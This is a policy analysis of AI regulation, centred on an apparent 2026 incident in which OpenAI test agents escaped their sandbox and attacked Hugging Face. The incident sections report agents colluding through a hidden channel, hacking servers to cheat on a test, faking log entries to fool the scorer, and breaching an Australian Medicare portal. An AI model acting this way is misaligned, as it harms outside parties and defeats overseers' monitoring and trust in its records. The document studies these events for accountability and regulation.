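On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to request changes to the law.

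The request addressed a gap in the law, which requires developers to publish risk reports only when they release a model. But OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that attacked only OpenAI's own systems would apparently not count. The company also did not say whether it would monitor its models in this way if the law stayed the same.

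Some observers suspected OpenAI of a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, although he thought the safeguards might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that start-ups could not absorb such costs. The objection has limited force while the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would be stronger if legislators extended those duties to smaller companies.

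### From voluntary auditors to state-assigned evaluators

California passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026, but neither requires a developer to have an audit. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. If someone later sues an audited developer over harm, a court can consider the audit but need not treat it as proof that the company was careful. From 2029, AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and reporting.

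In September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and recommend whether to require independent verification. At a hearing the next month, legislators questioned AI executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

On 7 December, the first day of the new session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also cover more companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's.

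Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. Developers would have to assess and address severe risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

Evaluators assigned by the state would not depend on the developer for their next contract, and working inside the company could let them see decisions that a published report leaves out. They might still grow too close to the company's staff.

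SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced the same day, goes further. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety work, research and serving customers, and independent checkers would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the share devoted to frontier research and require a minimum for reducing risk. The limits could slow dangerous research directly, but companies might relabel ordinary research as safety work. Their effectiveness would therefore depend heavily on how the state defined each category.

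Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both bills, and some OpenAI employees have publicly supported them. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028. An urgency clause could make it take effect sooner but needs a two-thirds vote.

### The draft federal law

Congress could override these laws before then. The Trump administration regards many state AI rules as obstacles to innovation. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on them. That December the president created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed restricting federal funds for states whose AI laws he considered burdensome.

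The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced, would create federal rules and, for three years, block state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. As written, it could conflict with parts of AB 1 and SB 27. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

Federal rules could spare companies from following several overlapping laws, and they would protect people in states that have no such laws. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the draft requires an independent third party to assess developers, which neither California nor New York does. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive, because it relies on general laws not written for AI models.

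But a draft can change a lot before it becomes law. Legislators in California and New York removed compulsory outside evaluation before passing their own acts. If Congress did the same and kept the override, Illinois could lose its evaluation requirement for three years with nothing to replace it.

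## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and who had to answer for it

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking real systems, and was relying on a test environment that should have had no internet access. The agents left that environment without being told to and attacked Hugging Face's servers to try to cheat on the test.

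The agents reached some private datasets and stole credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild part of its systems, but nobody was hurt. The breach was still an early test of several rules written for AI accidents, and it was unclear whether most of them applied.

### Who told whom

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents |
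| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage in an internal system, then repairs the system and resumes testing |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
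| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had found the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity.

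OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was less flattering. The alert of 19 July came eight days after the agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know what another team had seen in late May, so they fixed the damaged system without realising that agents were working together and reaching the internet. At Cruise, too, employees who knew an important fact had failed to get it to the people who needed it.

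OpenAI also admitted that it did not monitor the agents' written reasoning during these tests, though it did for much of its other work. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

According to OpenAI's published timeline, the company found the activity itself and then contacted Hugging Face. But in a complaint filed in November, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The attorney general treats the late discovery as a sign of "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's security and monitoring.

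The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the review and received regular briefings. The committee's power to delay a release was little use here, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved. The company has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. By late August, OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

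### Was it a critical safety incident?

California, New York and Illinois define the same four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: someone tampers with or steals a model's weights and a person is hurt, a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt, or a catastrophic risk comes about. The Hugging Face breach fits none of these three.

The remaining category covers deceptive models, and an incident must meet all three of its conditions:

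1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. The way it did so demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, noted that they might simply have used every means available to solve the task, and that the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Better evidence came in August, when outside investigators found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose records they examined had faked entries in them, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another.

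Even this evidence is open to argument. The fakes investigators found were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the test's automatic scorer, not the staff. A regulator could argue the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls, while OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test is different from evading supervision.

The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because the law excludes only evaluations meant to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would escape or falsify their records. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the narrower reading fits the law's wording better.

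Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because stealing data from one company is far less harmful than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the laws cover. However, OpenAI itself described the breach as a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. SB 53 lists a model escaping its developer's control as one route to catastrophe, so a regulator could cite OpenAI's statement as evidence, but the regulator would still have to show that the risk had materially increased.

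At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His office later added that the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The third condition reasonably supports Snow's conclusion, but he reached it more than two weeks before the investigators published their evidence of faked records.

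A mandatory report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary, which is less than OpenAI's own statement of 21 July contained. OpenAI would have had 15 days to send the report to the state office, and the public might not have seen it.

The narrow definition matters more when a company would rather not disclose an incident. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR could study the most capable internal models only because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

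### The case for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company must answer difficult questions about deception and risk before it has to report, when reporting is meant to help answer them. They would require companies to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. This would include events involving models that only a company's own staff use. Regulators could revise the list of reportable events as they learned more, and could investigate after a serious event.

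Such a rule might have required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in late May, since an agent reaching the internet without permission is both unexpected and a security failure. Officials could then have asked questions several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This assumes the observation would have reached whoever wrote the company's reports, and evidently it might not have. But a legal duty would at least have given OpenAI a reason to assign someone to collect such observations.

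Wider reporting has drawbacks. Engineers may have to write to a regulator while they are still trying to stop an attack, and reports can expose trade secrets or weaknesses that other attackers could use. A small state office that received every report could also easily miss the serious ones. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of agents misbehaving.

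A reporting duty might discourage safety work if it covers only what companies' risk assessments reveal, because companies would then have a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum standards for the assessments. They would also let companies send a brief notice during an emergency and the details later, and let them combine and anonymise some reports.

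Most of these remedies seem workable, but anonymous reports would be a poor way to hold companies accountable. Officials would learn how agents fail without learning which company kept having the same failure. Anonymous reports make more sense for minor incidents than for a model breaking into somebody else's computers.

### The European deadlines

The EU code of practice sets reporting deadlines by the kind of harm. Once a company learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company does not have to decide whether the model was deceptive or whether the event made a catastrophe more likely.

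On 20 July, OpenAI, a signatory to the code, linked its models to the attack, so its first report was due by 25 July if the code applied and the breach was serious enough. New York's 72-hour limit would have been shorter, but it applies only to critical safety incidents.

Neither OpenAI's July statement nor its August summary mentions a report to the EU's AI Office. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not have included the AI Office.

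Whether OpenAI had to send the AI Office a report is also disputed. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers argue this exemption puts internal tests outside the AI Office's authority.

The argument is strongest for the research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI can argue that it planned an isolated test, and the Commission can reply that the agents attacked a real company.

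If the exemption is as broad as these lawyers believe, the AI Office cannot use the Act to investigate accidents with a developer's most advanced models until the developer starts selling them. That would be hard to reconcile with the code, which requires companies to assess risks while they are still developing a model. Timing also complicates the case, because the reporting duty already applied in July but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August.

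### What METR and Redwood agreed not to examine

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that they agreed on seven questions with the company on 29 July:

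1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do?
4. How did their reasoning change over time?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last of the seven questions. All of them are about the agents or the test, not the company's managers. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, or how well the company had investigated the breach and planned to fix it.

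The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, was equally restrictive, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. It excluded the warning signs in late May and the alert of 19 July, which are the most useful dates for judging how closely OpenAI was watching its agents.

The investigators had good access within these limits. They took no payment, and OpenAI extended their planned two days on site to six. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI said were unredacted. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a hidden channel and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders could not have worked this out from OpenAI's first statement.

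But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model. They had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They warned that its analysis contained errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted in the text. Disclosing the terms is a strength because it lets readers see what the inquiry did not cover.

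Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. This criticism applies more to the terms than to the researchers. The lawyers who investigated the Cruise crash, by contrast, established which employees had known about the dragging and when. In its August summary, OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, but does not identify the people involved or explain why the observation in late May went no further.

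### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

On 29 September, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The lawsuit appears to be the first publicly known attempt to make a developer legally answerable for what its rogue AI did, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face is not suing. It has worked with OpenAI since July and joined a programme that gives it access to OpenAI's models for cyber defence.

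LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids knowingly accessing computers without permission. LASST is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets some private plaintiffs challenge a business practice that breaks another law.

#### Who knew?

LASST is likely to have difficulty with the word "knowingly". Lotz reports that LASST alleges the agents knew they lacked permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness".

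The agents' written reasoning supports the first allegation. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", and others declined to take part because they judged it unethical. Still, a judge may doubt that software can know something in the sense the law requires.

LASST needs evidence of what particular people understood to prove its allegation about employees. The observation in late May helps, but someone who sees an agent using the internet without permission does not necessarily know that agents will hack another company. LASST may need internal messages to prove more, and it can obtain those only if the case reaches discovery.

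#### Section 1714.46

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. California's legislature passed the rule in 2025 as AB 316.

OpenAI has said that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions. That may well be true, but it is not a defence under section 1714.46. OpenAI can still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, that something else caused the harm, or that nobody at the company had the knowledge the computer-crime law requires.

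#### Does LASST have standing?

LASST must also show that it has standing, meaning a right to bring the case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the hack.

California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), provided that the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit. LASST's argument is weaker because the association was responding to an insurer's treatment of the association's members, while LASST has to explain why an attack on an unrelated company forced it to spend anything.

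LASST has asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, rather than for damages. The law already forbids such access, but a court can punish a company for contempt if it breaks an order, so LASST could act faster after another breach. OpenAI said it had taken a series of actions since the incident and called the suit "completely without merit".

### The attorneys general

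State officials do not face the same problem with standing. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird directed OpenAI to preserve everything related to the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The states do not obtain any documents through such a letter, but it makes destroying them much riskier for OpenAI.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation the same month and then issued subpoenas. In the complaint he filed on 16 November, he says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

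His office did learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In its public statement of 28 July, OpenAI had mentioned only "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services. The two counts may cover different things, and OpenAI was still reviewing its records in July. But the difference suggests that a forum can miss a lot if it relies on what a company chooses to publish.

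Bonta argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He calls this a public nuisance, so he does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack as it happened. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over its tests. Boone reported that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices.

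This case seems stronger than LASST's, but public nuisance concerns harm to the community, and the attack on Hugging Face mainly harmed one business. Bonta will probably need the other incidents to show a danger to the general public. OpenAI says it has been open about what happened, and no court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

### The Australian Medicare portal

One of those other incidents took place in Australia on 19 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get into another health agency's data, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

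Documents released in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI was slow to disclose the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of agent runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company learned of it.

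The search may excuse much of the first delay, but not the second. OpenAI had said on 28 July it would keep notifying the owners of services affected by its models. Under a deadline like the EU code's five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, Australia would have heard by 17 August.

OpenAI sent its message to a public email address for reporting security weaknesses. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice it for almost 36 hours and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but it is reasonable to expect a company to telephone when its agent has broken into a government system.

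Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). His government set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. SB 53 would not have helped Australia, because nobody was injured and developers send their reports to California. A duty to tell the victim directly would have been more useful.

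### What each forum had obtained by December 2026

| Forum | What it could demand | What it had obtained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Information from management and a delay to a release | Briefings and oversight of the company's review |
| METR and Redwood Research | Only what OpenAI agreed to provide | About 1,300 transcripts, six days on site and a public report on the agents' behaviour |
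| California's Office of Emergency Services | A short report, if the breach was a critical safety incident | No mandatory report, because it judged that the breach fell below the threshold |
| The EU's AI Office | Documents, access to models and corrective measures, if the AI Act applies | Voluntary documents that it found insufficient, and replies that the Commission was still assessing |
| San Francisco Superior Court, in LASST's suit | Evidence from both sides and compliance with any order | No reported ruling |
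| The 15 attorneys general | Preservation of evidence, and more through investigations or lawsuits in their own states | A formal demand to preserve evidence, and a separate lawsuit by Iowa and seven other states |
| California's attorney general | Documents and answers under subpoena, and penalties or changes through a court | An admission of more than 80 losses of control, some redacted messages and a pending lawsuit |
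| Members of Congress | Records, but only by request unless a committee issues a subpoena | Little, according to Mission Local |
| The Australian government | An explanation, but not under any dedicated AI safety law | An email 83 days after the breach, with an offer of a briefing and supporting evidence |

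## Codes and regulation compared

The table compares two sets of voluntary measures with two binding laws.

| | White House commitments | EU code of practice | SB 53 | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The White House, with the companies' agreement | Independent experts appointed by the European Commission | Each large developer, on topics the law lists | New York City's council and its enforcement department |
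| Who is covered | The 16 companies that signed | Companies that sign, though the AI Act binds the rest too | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Employers whose hiring software carries enough weight in the decision |
| Who checks | Nobody officially | The AI Office, which can demand documents and access to models | The attorney general, without routine inspections | An auditor the employer pays, and a city department that relies mainly on complaints |
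| What a breach costs | Bad publicity | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company has also broken the Act | Up to $1 million per violation | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| How fast it can change | No set procedure | Review at least every two years | A developer can rewrite its framework at any time, but only legislators can change the law | The department can amend its rules, but only the council can change the law |
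| What a harmed person gets | Nothing | No compensation, but possibly help in proving a product defective | No right to sue over a breach | A notice and published audit figures, but no right to sue |

None of the four compensates anyone who is harmed, so victims still depend on general law. A binding standard is also not necessarily more demanding than a voluntary one. SB 53 is a statute, for example, but it leaves more of the wording to companies than the voluntary EU code does.

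### The case for codes

The people who build a model usually know most about how it might fail and what a safeguard would cost. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) add in *Management-Based Regulation* that managers tend to find their own organisation's rules reasonable, and so may follow them more readily than government rules. But companies have little reason to reveal what they know or to spend money on benefiting other people. That makes their expertise a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to let them decide the final text of the rules.

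A code can also be ready sooner than regulation. The EU's experts wrote theirs in about nine months, while New York took at least 18 months to start enforcing a law it had already passed. This comparison slightly favors codes, because the EU had already spent years agreeing on the duties that its code explains. But a company can also drop a promise quickly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

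Codes can cross borders more easily than laws. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let a company take the same approach in countries with different legal systems. The Seoul commitments attracted companies from four regions of the world, but many of those companies failed to publish the frameworks they had promised. A law can also reach abroad if it controls access to a large market. The AI Act, for example, applies to any general-purpose model sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based.

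The best argument for codes may be that legislators can watch what companies try and later require what works. SB 53 partly followed this pattern. California's legislature found, according to the text of the law reproduced by AGORA, that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. It therefore made reporting compulsory. The risk is that a code delays the law instead. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. A law based on a voluntary practice may also keep that practice's faults. SB 53, for example, still lets each company write its own framework, as the industry did before.

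Sometimes an industry code is the only option available. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) argued that reformers could not rely on the state alone to address algorithmic discrimination because American legislators were too reluctant to act. Katyal proposed codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. The argument is weaker now that several states and the EU have passed AI laws, though Congress still hasn't. Protecting whistleblowers also requires legislation, because companies can otherwise enforce confidentiality agreements against them.

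### The case for binding rules

A code applies only to the companies that sign it. Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code and Twitter left the disinformation code, but each still had to obey the related law. Laws have gaps too. In New York, for example, employers can avoid an audit of their hiring software by saying that their recruiters don't rely heavily on it.

Binding rules also put competitors on more equal terms. A developer that delays a model for extra tests loses less if its rivals have to do the same. This may be one reason OpenAI asked California for a stronger law after opposing SB 53, a reversal described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

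But the same duty can be a much heavier burden for a small firm. A $10 million testing programme is a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. California dealt with this by exempting smaller developers from most of SB 53. The legislature conceded in the law that smaller developers' models might pose a catastrophic risk in future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

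Laws also have a stronger claim to public legitimacy. Voters can remove legislators who write a bad law, but people whom a chatbot might harm have no vote on a developer's safety framework. One objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Winshell blames lobbying for the weakening of SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists some of the changes, including one that limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. Without that change, losing control of a model might have counted as an incident even when nobody was hurt, as in the Hugging Face breach.

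Regulatory capture is a serious problem, but it is a weak reason to prefer industry codes, because an industry has even more influence over rules it writes itself. It is a stronger reason to give outsiders a role in drafting and enforcing rules.

Rules can also become outdated. SB 53's definition of an incident looked inadequate within seven months. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. This review doesn't have to include the definition of an incident, and the department can only make recommendations. The EU's arrangement seems better suited to a fast-changing technology, because the Commission can update the detailed measures in the code without amending the Act.

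Another objection to binding rules is that they produce compliance on paper. In a model by Burnat and Davidson, an AI vendor can meet every visible requirement while doing too little to prevent harm, if regulators can act only on evidence that the vendor largely controls. They suggest adding evidence the vendor cannot withhold, such as independent audits and incident reports, and making the vendor pay according to the harm that occurs. The finding is theoretical rather than empirical, but it fits what happened in New York, where employers could keep poor audit results private. The objection applies at least as well to codes, which usually give outsiders even less access.

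### Shavell on liability and regulation

A legislature that wants to control a risk can let victims sue after the harm or regulate companies before it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, an economic analysis, identifies four considerations that bear on the choice:

- Knowledge. If companies understand a risk better than officials do, liability has an advantage, because the companies choose their own precautions and pay when those fail.
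- Ability to pay. The threat of damages is too weak if the harm could exceed everything the company owns.
- The chance of a lawsuit. Companies take too little care if victims often don't know who harmed them or can't afford to sue.
- Administrative cost. Courts need to act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check careful companies as well as careless ones.

Suppose a product causes $100 million of harm but the victims recover only $25 million from the company. Damages alone then give the company no reason to spend more than $25 million on preventing the harm.

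On these criteria, liability suits a case like *Raine* fairly well. The developer knows far more about its chatbot than any official does, it can afford to pay damages, and the family has a record of the conversations. Regulation is better suited to hiring software, because rejected applicants rarely learn what the software did. It is also better suited to catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

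SB 53 fits this reasoning only partly. It regulates catastrophic risk, but places most of its duties on the developers with the most revenue. The case for regulating in advance is strongest for smaller developers, because they could go bankrupt long before they had paid for a catastrophe. California can reply that few small companies can afford to train the large models the law covers, but that may change as computing gets cheaper.

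Shavell's considerations often conflict. With frontier models, the developer's inability to pay for all the harm it could cause favours regulation, while its greater knowledge of the risks than regulators have favours liability. That is a reason to use both, with regulators setting minimum precautions and courts dealing with harm that regulators failed to anticipate.

### Ayres and Braithwaite on escalating sanctions

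Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite were more concerned with how a regulator should use its powers. In their theory, responsive regulation, these powers form a pyramid. The regulator starts at the bottom with cheap, gentle measures such as persuasion, which it uses most often. If they fail, it moves up to warnings, penalties and eventually the loss of a licence.

A company cooperates more readily with gentle measures when it knows that severe ones could follow. According to Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, regulators can rely on persuasion when they have severe sanctions available, provided they also have a range of lesser ones. A regulator whose only sanction is closing a company down will seldom dare to use it.

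The EU's system for general-purpose models follows this pattern closely. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and can then demand information, evaluate a model, impose a fine or order a recall. The White House had only the bottom of the pyramid. SB 53 has little in the middle or at the top. Its only penalty is a fine of up to $1 million, and it provides no formal warning, order to correct a fault or power to suspend a model. The attorney general can still threaten to sue under other laws.

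The theory also requires third parties besides the regulator and the company. Braithwaite warns in *Responsive regulation* that without them, money will capture and corrupt regulation. The Midas Project fills this role in California, where it could compare OpenAI's conduct with a published framework. This is harder for outsiders in Europe because the AI Office's discussions are private and the public sees only summaries of the companies' reports.

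Braithwaite lists studies that support the theory, including research on tax enforcement and corporate crime, but he helped create it and so is not a neutral judge. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that regulators have found gradual escalation difficult in practice. He suggests that officials like the pyramid partly because it endorses the professional independence they want.

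A regulator can start gently with a nursing home that keeps poor records, because it can get tougher later if the records don't improve. With a frontier AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the harm may happen before the regulator can act again. For risks like that, it would make more sense to start near the top of the enforcement pyramid, with the power to delay a release.

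### Coglianese and Lazer on planning

Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a company's work they address. A technology-based rule specifies the equipment or method the company must use. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule requires the company to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

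Food safety is an example of this approach. American meat inspectors used to rely on the sight and smell of carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry companies to examine every stage of processing for hazards and identify the points where they could control them. For each point, a company had to set a limit, monitor whether it was met and decide what to do if a batch exceeded it.

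Management-based rules make the most sense when officials can't easily measure the harm and when companies differ too much, or change too quickly, for one method to suit them all. Both conditions hold for frontier models. Officials can't measure the harm from disasters that haven't happened, and a safeguard that works for this year's chatbot may not work for next year's agent. The theory therefore supports the basic design of SB 53 and of the EU code's safety chapter. It gives less support to the vague language in many companies' frameworks, because a plan needs limits that somebody can check.

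It also matters whether a company must follow its plan. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce their use, but lets them ignore the plan and keep it secret. SB 53 is stricter because developers must publish their frameworks and comply with them. The food rules go further still, letting inspectors read a meat company's plan and all related records and take their own samples. The company breaks the rules if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated food. No California official has comparable powers over AI developers, and SB 53 sets no test for whether a framework is good enough.

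Selection rates are easy to measure, so the city could have written Local Law 144 as a performance-based rule with a minimum impact ratio. Instead, the law requires employers to publish the ratio, in the hope that they will act on it. Coglianese and Lazer would call this a basic form of management-based regulation. A minimum ratio would have been simpler to enforce, but employers might have adjusted their software to meet it without making the software any better at choosing people.

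### When a fine is large enough

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion can save $10 million by skipping a safety duty. If it cares only about money, it will comply when the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) exceeds $10 million.

SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which cannot deter a developer that would save $10 million by skipping a duty. Even if the fine were certain, the developer would be $9 million better off. A court would have to find more than ten violations to make skipping the duty unprofitable, or more than 50 if the chance of being fined were one in five. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how courts count violations, which the law does not specify.

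A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the maximum under the AI Act, would be $600 million. It deters the developer if the chance of paying it is above about 1.7 per cent ($10 million divided by $600 million). If the developer expects a fine of only a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, the chance has to be above about 17 per cent, which a small regulator may struggle to achieve.

The calculation leaves out reputation, investors and lawsuits. Suppose a developer caught skipping the duty would also lose $80 million through cancelled contracts, more expensive financing and damages. With California's $1 million fine, its total loss would be $81 million, and it should comply once the chance of being caught passes about 12 per cent. Nearly all of the deterrence comes from losses other than the fine, so a law with small fines can still work if it makes bad conduct public.

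Losing customers or investors, or having to pay damages, is a less dependable penalty than a fine. Customers may not care about a risk that has yet to hurt anyone, and investors may even welcome a faster release. Nobody can sue for damages until there is a victim. SB 53 also exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised incident totals, so customers and investors won't learn from them which company to avoid.

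The example also assumes that someone at the company weighs the costs and makes a decision. At Cruise, a paralegal filed an incomplete report because he had misunderstood a colleague's reply. A larger fine might have persuaded executives to have someone check his work, but it would not have changed what he did, because he did not realize he was making a decision.

### A study of 480 AI incidents

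Researchers have little evidence on whether codes or laws do more to prevent harm from AI. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare legal regimes. The researchers started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Limiting these to 2020–2026 and removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases left 480 incidents.

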